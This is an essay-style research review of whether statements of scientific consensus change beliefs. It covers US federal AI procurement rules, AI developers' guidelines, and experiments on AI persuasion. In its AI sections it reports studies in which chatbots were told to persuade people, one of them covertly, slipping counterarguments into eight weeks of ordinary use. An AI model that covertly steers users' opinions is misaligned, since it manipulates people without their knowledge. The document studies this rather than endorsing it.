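In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order aims to stop agencies buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", a category in which the order includes diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies may buy only language models that meet the two principles set out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum implementing the order.

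- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them.

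A company could comply with both principles and still have its model state the consensus on climate change, because that is a truthful answer to a factual question. But "scientific inquiry" is a process, and the principle that mentions it doesn't specify how much weight a model should give to its conclusions. The effect of the clause on uncertainty depends heavily on which sources count as reliable. If a federal buyer treated both the CDC's page on vaccines and autism and the World Health Organization's review as reliable, its sources would contradict each other. A model could then seem to need to express more uncertainty than the studies justify.

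The neutrality principle raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whether a statement is scientific or ideological. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order, recommended removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. That recommendation applies to the guidance and doesn't make climate science an "ideological dogma" under the order. But a cautious company might see climate change listed with diversity and soften its model's answers about climate to be safe. The memorandum contains no evidence that the budget office intended this.

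The requirements have taken effect. GovExec (2025) reported that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules, and that the budget office also told them to modify existing contracts. Crowell & Moring warned suppliers to check the new clauses because they could lose the contract if they break them. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers in a policy letter that federal agencies must enforce both principles when they procure language models.

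These conditions apply to what the government buys and don't regulate the answers ChatGPT or Grok gives private citizens. They could still affect those answers if a company found it cheaper to train one model for everyone than to keep a separate one for federal customers.

### Where each rule stands in the argument

| Rules | On a factual question | Closest position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Emphasise the best-supported view, leave out nothing material, don't persuade | The gateway belief model's case against silence, without its aim of changing support for policy |
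| Anthropic | Match confidence to the evidence, even against official bodies, and give several views where consensus is lacking | Miller's test of whether agreement rests on knowledge |
| xAI | Be sceptical of mainstream authority and look for sources from all parties | The critics' doubts about who may declare a consensus, without Miller's way of telling good agreement from bad |
| US government | Be truthful, nonpartisan and open about uncertainty | Kahan's wish to separate facts from political sides, though officials decide what counts as political |

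These instructions match the critics' arguments only loosely. Pearce and colleagues accept that humans are warming the planet and would not support an assistant that gave discredited views equal space. The US rules are meant to keep politics out of factual answers, a goal Kahan shares, but they address bias in the model, while he studied how listeners' loyalties affect what they believe.

The choice between these approaches depends partly on two questions of fact. The first is whether consensus statements change beliefs, and for how long. If they do, an assistant that follows OpenAI's rule against omission will also change many people's minds. If they mostly provoke reactance, the assistant will need to word honest reports more carefully. The second is whether the effect changes when the speaker is an AI. Anthropic's warning about influencing many people matters more if users trust an assistant's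 account of expert opinion than if they discount it as a machine's guess.

These rules all rely on the assistant to know which questions experts have settled and which are still open. An assistant that judges this badly could follow its developer's instructions and still report a consensus that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

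## What experiments show about beliefs, backlash and lasting effects

A single consensus message greatly improves people's understanding of what scientists think and makes them slightly more likely to agree. The best estimate of both effects comes from *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified (GM) food and vaccination. On average, one message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12.

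The first effect is medium-sized and the second is very small. Experiments on climate change and GM food gave very similar results, but there were too few on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

### The 27-country test

Nearly all the earlier climate experiments took place in the United States and a few other rich countries. In the summer of 2023, Većkalov and colleagues ran the same experiment on 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% of climate scientists call it a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

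The table compares the people who read only the 97% message with the control group.

| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that it is human-caused | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

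The message raised perceived consensus in every country, though by different amounts. Its effects on belief were small and did not clearly vary between countries. *Communicating consensus among climate scientists increases estimates of consensus* (van Stekelenburg, Bleize and colleagues, 2024) also reports higher estimates and stronger belief "across the globe".

The researchers found weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action. The data were about 1.6 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. This is only limited evidence against the gateway belief model. In the 2019 gateway experiment, the effect on support was about a tenth of the effect on perceived consensus. The same proportion here would give an effect on support of 0.05, which is inside the confidence interval. Even 10,000 people are too few to distinguish an effect that small from zero, and the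 difference might reasonably not matter to a campaigner.

### Why estimates move more than beliefs

People who have just read "97%" can repeat it when asked about the consensus, but their beliefs also depend on what else they have read, whom they trust and how they vote. In the experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by only about 0.24 points out of 100. Participants in the 27-country test initially underestimated the consensus by an average of 12 points. Closing that gap completely should raise belief by about three points, or 0.12 standard deviations if people's beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points.

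People who already accept a claim also can't become much more convinced of it. This may have affected the results of Kerr and Wilson's (2018) experiment on psychology students in New Zealand, reported in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*. Some students read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, some read that 63% do, and a control group read neither.

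| Message | Estimated consensus before | Estimated consensus after | Belief in human-caused climate change (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% agree | 79% | 92% | 5.47 |
| 63% agree | 79% | 67% | 5.44 |
| None | 80% | 80% | 5.44 |

The low figure lowered estimates about as much as the high figure raised them, but the groups' beliefs hardly differed. With 120 to 150 students in each group, the experiment had only about a one in six chance of detecting an effect of 0.12, so it can't rule one out. Kerr and Wilson did find an indirect effect of the 97% message on belief, through perceived consensus. But that result relies on a correlation between estimates and beliefs, which has the weakness described earlier.

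The same experiment did change beliefs about GM food, where the students' initial estimate of the consensus was much lower. Reading that 97% of food scientists consider GM food safe raised the students' estimate from 57% to 87%. Their belief that it is safe was 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale than the control group's, an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The students probably had fewer fixed opinions about GM food than about the climate, and they had more to learn about what scientists thought.

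Kerr and Wilson invented the 97% figure for GM food to match the climate message, and they acknowledge that nobody had measured the real level of agreement. The students still moved most of the way towards it. So a manufactured consensus can persuade people just as a real one does, and a consensus message's success is not evidence that its number is right.

### Vaccines in Poland

Three Polish studies show how misleading the correlation between perceived consensus and belief can be. In the first, reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, 699 adults estimated what share of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe. Their estimates correlated at 0.69 with their belief that the vaccines work, which is very high for an opinion survey.

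The researchers then ran two experiments, with 612 and 1,051 people, in which some participants read that 97% of medical scientists agree that the vaccines are safe. In the second, the message added that they are effective. These participants' estimates of the consensus rose about 10 points more than the control group's. The message did not consistently change people's worry about the vaccines, their belief that the vaccines work or their support for vaccination policies, or, in the second experiment, their intentions to get vaccinated.

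Part of the correlation between people's estimates of the consensus and their belief that the vaccines work probably reflects trust in scientists. In the survey, trust correlated at 0.69 with the estimates and at 0.72 with the belief. If trust were the only link between them, they would correlate at 0.69 × 0.72, or about 0.50. Their observed correlation was 0.69, so trust could account for much of it, but not all. People may also guess that experts share their own opinion.

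Given these null results, the message probably had a smaller effect than average on these people, though a very small benefit remains possible. In one half of the larger experiment, participants answered the questions both before and after the message, which gave roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect on belief as large as the meta-analysis average of 0.12. In the other half, participants answered only afterwards, and the chance was about one in three.

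The experiments also took place in December 2021 and June 2022, when anyone in Poland who wanted a vaccine could get one and people had had a long time to make up their minds. In the second experiment, unvaccinated participants rated their intention to get a first dose at about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and few of them were undecided.

### What a false petition does

The discredited petition that lowered support for action in the study by Logemann and colleagues is the opposite kind of message. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes the two experiments behind that study. In the smaller one, all 207 participants first read a true consensus message, and some then saw the misinformation. Those who saw it lowered their estimates of scientific agreement and, to a lesser extent, their belief that climate change is happening. The larger experiment had 755 participants.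 Both samples leaned liberal and well educated, so the misinformation affected even people inclined to accept climate science.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment with 2,167 people that tested what happens when people see both a true message about the scientific consensus and misinformation. The true message alone raised estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points, and misinformation alone lowered them by 9. People who saw both showed no gain, although adding the two effects together would predict a rise of about 11 points.

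This supports the idea that opposing campaigns hid any effect of consensus messages in the polls Kahan examined. Participants in most experiments hear only one side, but many people who ask an assistant will already have heard the opposing claim. Warning people in advance about misleading campaigns protected some of the message's effect, so it may help if the assistant explains what is wrong with a claim like the petition's as well as giving the true figure.

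### Does it backfire?

A message backfires if it leaves people further from the scientists' view than they would have been without it. Reactance is a milder problem, because someone can find a message annoying and still learn from it, or ignore it.

The dispute over reactance began in 2019, when Ma and colleagues reported that a climate consensus message irritated Republicans and Independents who doubted climate change, and that this irritation was associated with less support for climate policy. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the messages don't cause reactance, although they too found that conservatives considered the messages more manipulative than liberals did. In 2021 Chinn and Hart again found reactance, mostly among Republicans.

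None of these studies reported whether people who saw the message ended up less supportive overall. Ma and colleagues estimated only an indirect effect through irritation, and that estimate has the same weakness as the gateway belief model's indirect effects.

In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 American samples with a total of 19,200 participants. The average effect of consensus messages on beliefs about climate change, worry, perceived risk and support for policy, taken together, was 0.09. They also compared consensus messages with other attempts to change climate attitudes, such as appeals to emotion or morality.

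| Political group | Effect of consensus messages (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Effect of other messages (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Conservatives | 0.06 | −0.003 to 0.13 | 0.08 |

The result for conservatives nearly rules out harm on average but is far from showing a benefit. The gap in the message's effect between liberals and conservatives was 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.12, so the message may work equally well for both groups or hardly at all for conservatives. Rode and colleagues acknowledge that 20 samples gave them little power to detect such a difference. All the data date from 2019 or earlier.

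An average can hide people who moved in the opposite direction, and the message may work less well in some settings than in others. Rode and colleagues calculate from the spread of results that the effect on conservatives in a new study could plausibly range from −0.06, which would be a very small backfire, to 0.19.

In Poland, people who saw the vaccine message were more likely than the control group to say that their message irritated them, seemed to impose an opinion or made them think of counterarguments. The difference was about 0.45 standard deviations, and it was larger among people who distrusted scientists. But people who felt more of this reactance did not turn further against vaccines. The control message was about brushing teeth, so the experiment can't separate annoyance at the consensus from annoyance at yet another message about COVID-19.

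The researchers also tried to soften the message by first acknowledging that the public was divided. It made no detectable difference to attitudes.

### Ideology and trust in 27 countries

Većkalov and colleagues found that the message raised estimates of the consensus more among people with less trust in climate scientists, and they found weak evidence that it also did so among people on the right. Both groups had started with lower estimates, so they had more to correct. The researchers had expected a larger effect among people with more trust and an equal effect across the political spectrum.

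Politics still made a difference. Among people who started with the same estimate, say 75%, those on the left tended to revise it further than those on the right. Right-leaning people seem to have given the message a little less credit, but they revised their estimates more overall because they started further from the truth.

Većkalov and colleagues call consensus messaging "non-polarizing", but they tested for differences by ideology and trust only in people's estimates of what scientists think. Kahan's argument is mainly about what people believe themselves. The American meta-analysis is the better evidence on belief, and its figures are compatible with a slight widening of the gap between left and right.

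### A possible backfire on nuclear power

A 2026 experiment on nuclear power with 1,624 American participants seems at first to show a backfire. Participants guessed what share of scientists, Democrats or Republicans support expanding nuclear energy, read the actual figure and guessed again. People who read that 65% of scientists support it raised their estimates, though conservatives raised theirs less. But according to the researchers' mediation analysis, the higher estimates led people to view nuclear power less favourably and to trust scientists less.

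The design can't support that conclusion. Every participant read a figure, so there was no control group without one, and the researchers measured attitudes only at the end. Suppose one participant guesses that 30% of scientists support nuclear power and another guesses 60%. Both read "65%" and believe it, so the first raises her estimate by 35 points and the second by 5. If the first already disliked nuclear power more, the larger rise will be associated with a more negative attitude, even though the message worsened neither person's attitude.

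In the same experiment, reading what their own party thinks lowered people's estimates of the party's support. That could also be a backfire, but the same drop would occur if people had guessed too high and then accepted the true figure. The 65% figure also describes majority support for policy, so the experiment is a poor guide to messages about near-unanimous agreement on a fact.

### Czech doctors and COVID-19 vaccination

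The best evidence that a consensus message can produce a lasting change in behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors there in February 2021 and found that 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines and 90% had been or planned to be vaccinated. Only 24% of the doctors they contacted replied, but 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, so the survey was probably close to accurate.

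The public had a very different impression. In a sample of 2,101 adults chosen to resemble the population, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%. Most people thought doctors were split over the vaccines rather than against them.

In March 2021, the researchers showed half of this sample three charts of the doctors' answers, each with a short summary. The other half saw nothing about the survey. Over the next nine months, both groups regularly reported whether they had been vaccinated.

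- Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts gave estimates of doctors' views that were 5 to 6 percentage points higher than the control group's.
- They were about 3 points more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated.
- From July to November, when any adult could get a vaccine, they were 3.5 to 4.4 points more likely to have had one.

The last figure is a range because the result depends on which differences between the groups the researchers adjusted for. The group that saw the charts happened to start out slightly less vaccinated and less confident in doctors' support. Adjusting for this gives 4.4 points, and the analysis they had planned in advance gives 3.5. Each estimate has a margin of error of about three points.

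Between 70% and 75% of the control group had been vaccinated by then, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly a seventh. An effect of four percentage points means one more person vaccinated for every 25 who read the charts, which is a large effect for a few minutes' reading. The control group didn't catch up during a severe wave of COVID-19 in November, so the charts did more than speed up vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

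People might have claimed to be vaccinated to please the researchers. As a check, the same people were later asked about their vaccination status by a separate company, and only two who had reported being vaccinated gave a different answer. People who had seen the charts were also just as willing and able to provide details from their official vaccination certificates as those who had not.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. If a lasting rise of 5 or 6 points in estimated support produced four extra points of vaccination, each point of estimated support added about 0.7 points. At that rate, correcting the whole 30-point misperception would have persuaded almost everyone who was still unvaccinated, which is hard to believe. Perhaps people's estimates rose much further at first and fell back after the charts had influenced their decision. The charts also showed what doctors were doing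 themselves and would recommend to patients, which may have mattered more than the percentage who trusted the vaccines. The true effect on vaccination could also be closer to one point than four.

The Czech and Polish results probably differ for several reasons. When Czech participants saw the charts, only 9% had been vaccinated and many hadn't yet had to decide. They saw results from a large, recent survey of doctors in their own country, while the Polish participants read one sentence about unnamed "medical scientists", which many considered less credible than the message about teeth. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

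### Climate beliefs after six months

The evidence that climate messages have lasting effects is weaker. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, gave about a third of their 1,300 American participants the results of a survey of climate scientists, in which 94% agreed that global warming is under way and 88% that human activities are accelerating it. Participants then rated how likely each claim was to be true, from 0% to 100%.

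| Claim | Immediate effect (points) | After six months (points) | 95% confidence interval after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is under way | 5.9 | 3.3 | −1.8 to 8.3 |
| Human activities are accelerating it | 5.1 | 2.5 | −2.4 to 7.4 |

The estimates suggest that about half the effect survived, but the data are also consistent with the effect disappearing or not fading. Only 747 people completed the second survey. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 2,600 to reliably detect the first lasting effect and 5,200 to detect the second.

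In the follow-up, people who had read the scientists' views were still more likely than the control group to expect a sizeable rise in temperature by 2050, but they had also become more likely to expect a sizeable fall. Information about global warming shouldn't have both effects, so at least one is probably due to chance.

The message also did not make people more willing to pay. Each participant had a chance of winning $50 and could promise part of it to a group that promotes energy efficiency. Those who had seen the figures promised 78 cents more on average, which was within the margin of error of about $1.50. They were also no more likely to think that governments needed to act immediately. Deryugina and Shurchkov note that this is consistent with people treating climate scientists as authorities on the climate but not on policy, which would be a sensible response.

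Another third of the participants read that the "overwhelming majority" of scientists agree, without any numbers. Their beliefs hardly differed from the control group's. This is some evidence that the percentage matters, as van der Linden argues, but the version with numbers also named the survey they came from. Even so, 65% of the people who read that version doubted that the figures represented all the scientists who know about the climate. Most of the doubters thought that scientists who publish in top journals might differ from the rest.

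Increases in people's estimates of the consensus seem to last at least a little while. In Poland, the gain was 9.6 points right after the message and 6.8 points a week later.

### How far to trust the designs

In many of these experiments, researchers ask people for an estimate, give them the right answer and then ask again, so participants can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Većkalov and colleagues tried to disguise the purpose by telling participants that they would get one of 20 random news topics and by asking about the film *Dune 2* between the message and the final questions. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a preprint about this objection, concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions. In Poland, a gain remained after a week, which also suggests that people were doing more than repeating what they had just read.

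Asking people to guess first may also make the message stronger. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* takes the idea from research on breast cancer, in which women guessed their lifetime risk at 46% on average, when it was 13%. Those who guessed before learning the true figure felt relieved that it was so much lower. Većkalov and colleagues used the technique because they expected the contrast to make the 97% figure more striking. Assistants don't normally ask users to guess first, so their consensus statements may have less effect than the ones in these experiments.

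Asking people about their beliefs first could have the opposite effect, if they then try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. A study of medicinal cannabis found signs of this. The second Polish experiment tested it by asking only half the participants about their beliefs beforehand, and found no difference between the two halves.

The 27-country test had the most varied participants, but they were not representative. The researchers recruited mostly through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, and got 634 people in Germany and 9 in Lebanon. Overall, 68% had a university degree. Participants' average estimate of the consensus was 85%, well above the 68% in the six-country European survey described earlier. The message might have a larger effect on a less informed public, who would have more to learn, provided they trusted it as much.

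Almost half of the people who opened the survey didn't finish it. Those who left right after a consensus message had given lower estimates than those who stayed, so the final sample lacks some of the people whose reactions matter most. But slightly more people left after the message about dentists, which suggests that those who left were bored rather than offended.

Nearly all these studies test a single exposure. Repeating the message may reinforce it, especially for people who have since heard contrary claims. But each repetition may also have less effect, since people who already knew the 97% figure learned less from it. An assistant that mentions the consensus in every conversation about the climate would soon be telling regular users what they already know.

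### Predictions that failed

Experiments count against Kahan's view that low estimates of the consensus mostly express identity. A single message raised those estimates in dozens of experiments, and in the 27-country test it also raised them among people on the right. The evidence is much stronger for his broader doubt that the message would change many minds, and for the small effects on belief that he found in his 2017 reanalysis.

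Chinn and Hart warned that well-meaning messages could "inadvertently calcify positions against climate action". The irritation they found is probably real, but pooled results for American conservatives show no sign that it hardens their views on average.

Supporters of the messages have also claimed too much. The pooled effect was no larger for conservatives than for liberals, so on average the messages did not reduce polarisation along party lines. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* states that consensus information has reduced it in several cases, which may be true.

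The gateway belief model's prediction about support for action has done poorly in experiments that its authors did not run. The 27-country test, the Polish experiments and the American donation test found no effect, although each could have missed a tiny one. Većkalov and colleagues also expected the extra sentence about a crisis to increase worry and support. It increased neither, perhaps because participants already thought that 84% of climate scientists would call climate change a crisis.

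The Czech result also fits the model poorly, but for a different reason. The effect barely shrank between people's estimates of what doctors think and vaccination itself. Getting a vaccine may be an easier step than backing a climate policy, because it is a private decision on which people already want a doctor's advice.

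## Whether the effect changes when the speaker is an AI

Unlike the participants in most consensus experiments, someone using an assistant has usually asked for the information and can argue back. They may also doubt that a chatbot knows what scientists think. Any of these differences could make a consensus message work better or worse.

Researchers have run many experiments on AI persuasion since 2024, but most instruct a model to change someone's mind using any arguments. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to either an AI that reported expert agreement or one that explained the evidence. They do show how much more persuasive a conversation is than a written message, and what makes people discount an AI's claims.

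### Messages and conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models, when told to argue for a position on a British political issue, persuaded people more in a conversation than in a single message. GPT-4o's conversations moved opinion 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than its messages, which implies shifts of about 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a message. GPT-4.5's conversations moved opinion 52% further than its messages. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

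If conversation helped consensus messages by the same proportion, their average effect on belief would rise from 0.12 standard deviations to about 0.17 or 0.18, which is still small. The actual increase may be smaller. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, mainly because it supplied more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speeds and message lengths. "97% of climate scientists agree" is one short fact, and an assistant can't deliver it faster than a poster can. So conversation should mostly help answers that explain the evidence, although an assistant can also use it to address doubts about the consensus, such as questions about what the other 3% think.

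The gateway belief model predicts that changed beliefs will lead to support for action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI changed both people's attitudes and their behaviour, but the two effects were not correlated. The political actions were not specifically about climate, so this isn't a direct test of the model. But it is a reason not to assume that the answer which changes the most minds will also change the most behaviour.

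### What people ask for

In these experiments, researchers assigned participants to talk to a persuasive AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

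A question about vaccines falls somewhere between the two. The user raised the topic, so she will get a full answer about it, unlike someone whose chatbot slips in an argument while helping with a spreadsheet. But an assistant that answers her and then stops isn't campaigning. The 21 points are therefore a poor estimate of a consensus statement's effect.

People also learn from chatbots that aren't trying to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked British participants to research topics including climate change and COVID-19 policy, using either a chatbot or a search engine (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Participants became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by nearly the same amount in both groups. In a separate experiment, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive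 made no detectable difference. Perhaps people with their own research task take the facts they need and ignore the rest.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that an AI shifted opinions even when it wasn't instructed to persuade. OpenAI's rule that an assistant shouldn't try to persuade the user restricts the model's aims, but it can't guarantee that the user's opinion won't change.

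Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world at all, even though every political campaign has access to the technology. The eight-week experiment supports the suspicion that studies overstate everyday influence. But not seeing an effect in elections is weak evidence against a small effect, for the same reason that Kahan's flat opinion polls were weak evidence against consensus messages.

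### How often ChatGPT mentions expert agreement

Assistants already use consensus messages without being asked. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 149 American students use ChatGPT to check information about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths. The researchers then counted the kinds of argument in ChatGPT's replies.

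| ChatGPT's replies contained | Flu vaccination | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | 100% | 100% |
| An appeal to agreement among experts | 43.6% | 91.9% |
| A statement from an official body | 38.9% | 60.4% |

Whenever ChatGPT mentioned expert agreement, it also gave an explanation. It mentioned agreement about twice as often for climate change as for the other subject, which may be because people have written so much about the climate consensus. If so, ChatGPT is repeating the consensus that campaigns made famous, however strongly experts agree on either subject.

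After the conversations, the students' average misconception score fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale for the flu vaccine but stayed at 2.20 for climate change. These results don't show that appeals to consensus are ineffective, because the students had fewer misconceptions about the climate to begin with and every conversation also contained explanations. Every group used ChatGPT, so some of the improvement on flu could have come from answering the same questions twice.

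In a typical reply, ChatGPT referred to an "overwhelming scientific consensus" without giving a percentage or citing a survey. When Deryugina and Shurchkov gave people a similar phrase without numbers, their beliefs hardly changed. Students who used the older ChatGPT may therefore have been getting the weaker version of the message.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would start with people who put a factual question to an assistant, and would randomly assign the first answer they get:

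- the evidence, with no mention of what experts think;
- the percentage of experts who agree and the survey it comes from, with no other evidence;
- both;
- an answer on an unrelated subject.

The first two answers should be about the same length, or the experiment would partly measure how much information people received. The researchers should let people ask follow-up questions, since that is the main difference between an assistant and a poster. Some people in the first group would then ask what scientists think, and the assistant would have to tell them. The fair comparison would therefore be between first answers, regardless of what came up later. The researchers should not instruct the model to persuade anyone.

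The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two of the groups. If only 40% of that difference remained after a month, detecting the remainder would take nearly 10,000 people in each group.

*Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026), a study of climate misinformation in China, varies whether the AI that corrects a false claim is foreign or domestic, and whether the correction discloses its evidence. The study can test whether disclosing evidence helps, but it has no condition in which the AI reports expert agreement.

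### ChatGPT argues for the economists

The closest thing to a large AI consensus campaign is a study that ran from 17 December 2025 to 4 January 2026. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic views that academic economists mostly reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' consensus without making up evidence.

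Three of the four groups read a warning before the conversation. One group read that AI systems may still show bias despite efforts to prevent it. Another read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party the participant opposed. The third group's warning, the strongest, added true information linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party. Democrats saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

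| Warning | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI may be biased | About the same | None detectable |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35) |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40) |

The fall of 1.20 points is 0.84 standard deviations, seven times the average effect of a consensus message on belief. That comparison favors ChatGPT because every participant had a conversation, so nobody knows how far answers would have drifted without one, and people chosen for endorsing a view tend to endorse it less strongly when asked again. Many Americans may also have only weak opinions about trade deficits. Even so, 34% of the people who saw no warning gave up the mistaken view entirely, and it's hard to believe most of them would have done so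 by chance.

ChatGPT chose its own arguments, so we can't tell from the result how much of the persuasion came from saying that economists agree. The researchers also let it decide what the consensus was on each topic. Pearce and colleagues objected to similar hidden judgements in the 97% figure, but critics of that figure could at least download the ratings and dispute them. Participants in this study would have had to ask to find out which economists agreed, and on exactly what.

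The strongest warning cut the share of people who gave up the mistaken view from 34% to 22%. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued more during the conversation than people who saw no warning, so they hadn't lost interest. Kahan could find support in this behavior, because it looks like they were defending a side.

But his theory also predicts that the warning will matter most to committed partisans and for views their party holds. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, and the warning still worked when a participant's mistaken view went against her party's usual position. The subgroups were too small to rule out moderate differences. A simpler explanation is that people give less weight to a source they have been led to think is slanted, which is sensible whatever their politics.

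Kahan's practical advice is sound either way. An assistant that sounds partisan will be less convincing about facts. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

### Which warnings work

General warnings had no detectable effect in that experiment, but they reduced persuasion in another. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. These warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% on average across topics (confidence interval 37% to 60%). The average absolute reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The warnings did not significantly lower general trust in AI.

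DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning described the AI as honest but flawed, while Orchinik and Rand's suggested that it might have a motive. People seem to disregard the first warning but resist the AI after the second. Unlike DiGiuseppe and Robison, Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they caution that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently.

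If people resist consensus messages because they suspect a motive, OpenAI's rule against persuasion may make users more receptive to its assistant's consensus statements. A user who believes the assistant is only reporting what experts think has less reason to discount the report. But she may not believe that, and OpenAI, which wrote the rule, isn't a neutral source.

### Trusting the chatbot and trusting the scientists

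People rate a chatbot as a slightly worse source than a scientist. In a German experiment from February 2024, 1,059 adults read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to a chatbot or to a human scientist. On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The gap in the information's credibility was smaller, at 5.38 for the scientist and 4.96 for the chatbot. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources had no detectable effect on trust, which fits the pattern of people ignoring warnings that a source is merely imperfect. More than half the participants in that experiment failed a question about whether they had seen the disclaimer.

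Lower ratings don't necessarily mean less influence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk to an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Their confidence in the belief fell by similar amounts whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than who was making them.

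Consensus statements may be an exception. A listener can assess an explanation of the greenhouse effect on its merits, at least a little, but she can't assess "97% of climate scientists agree" without trusting whoever counted and whoever is reporting the count. When an AI assistant reports it, she has to trust the assistant as well as the scientists.

The trusting listener in the case for the gateway belief model starts out 40% sure of a claim and would be 92% sure if she knew that experts agreed on it. Suppose she hears that they agree from an assistant, which she thinks would report agreement 95% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. She should then be about 75% sure that the experts agree, and 71% sure of the claim. That is 21 points lower than if she had no doubts about the assistant, although she trusts scientists as much as before. For the wary listener the difference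 is only about 5 points, 52% instead of 57%, because expert agreement never counted for much with him.

An assistant can recover most of the loss by naming a survey or assessment that the user can look up. Naming a source matters more for an AI than for a poster making the same claim in a doctor's waiting room, because the clinic has already vouched for the poster.

### Falsehoods persuade too

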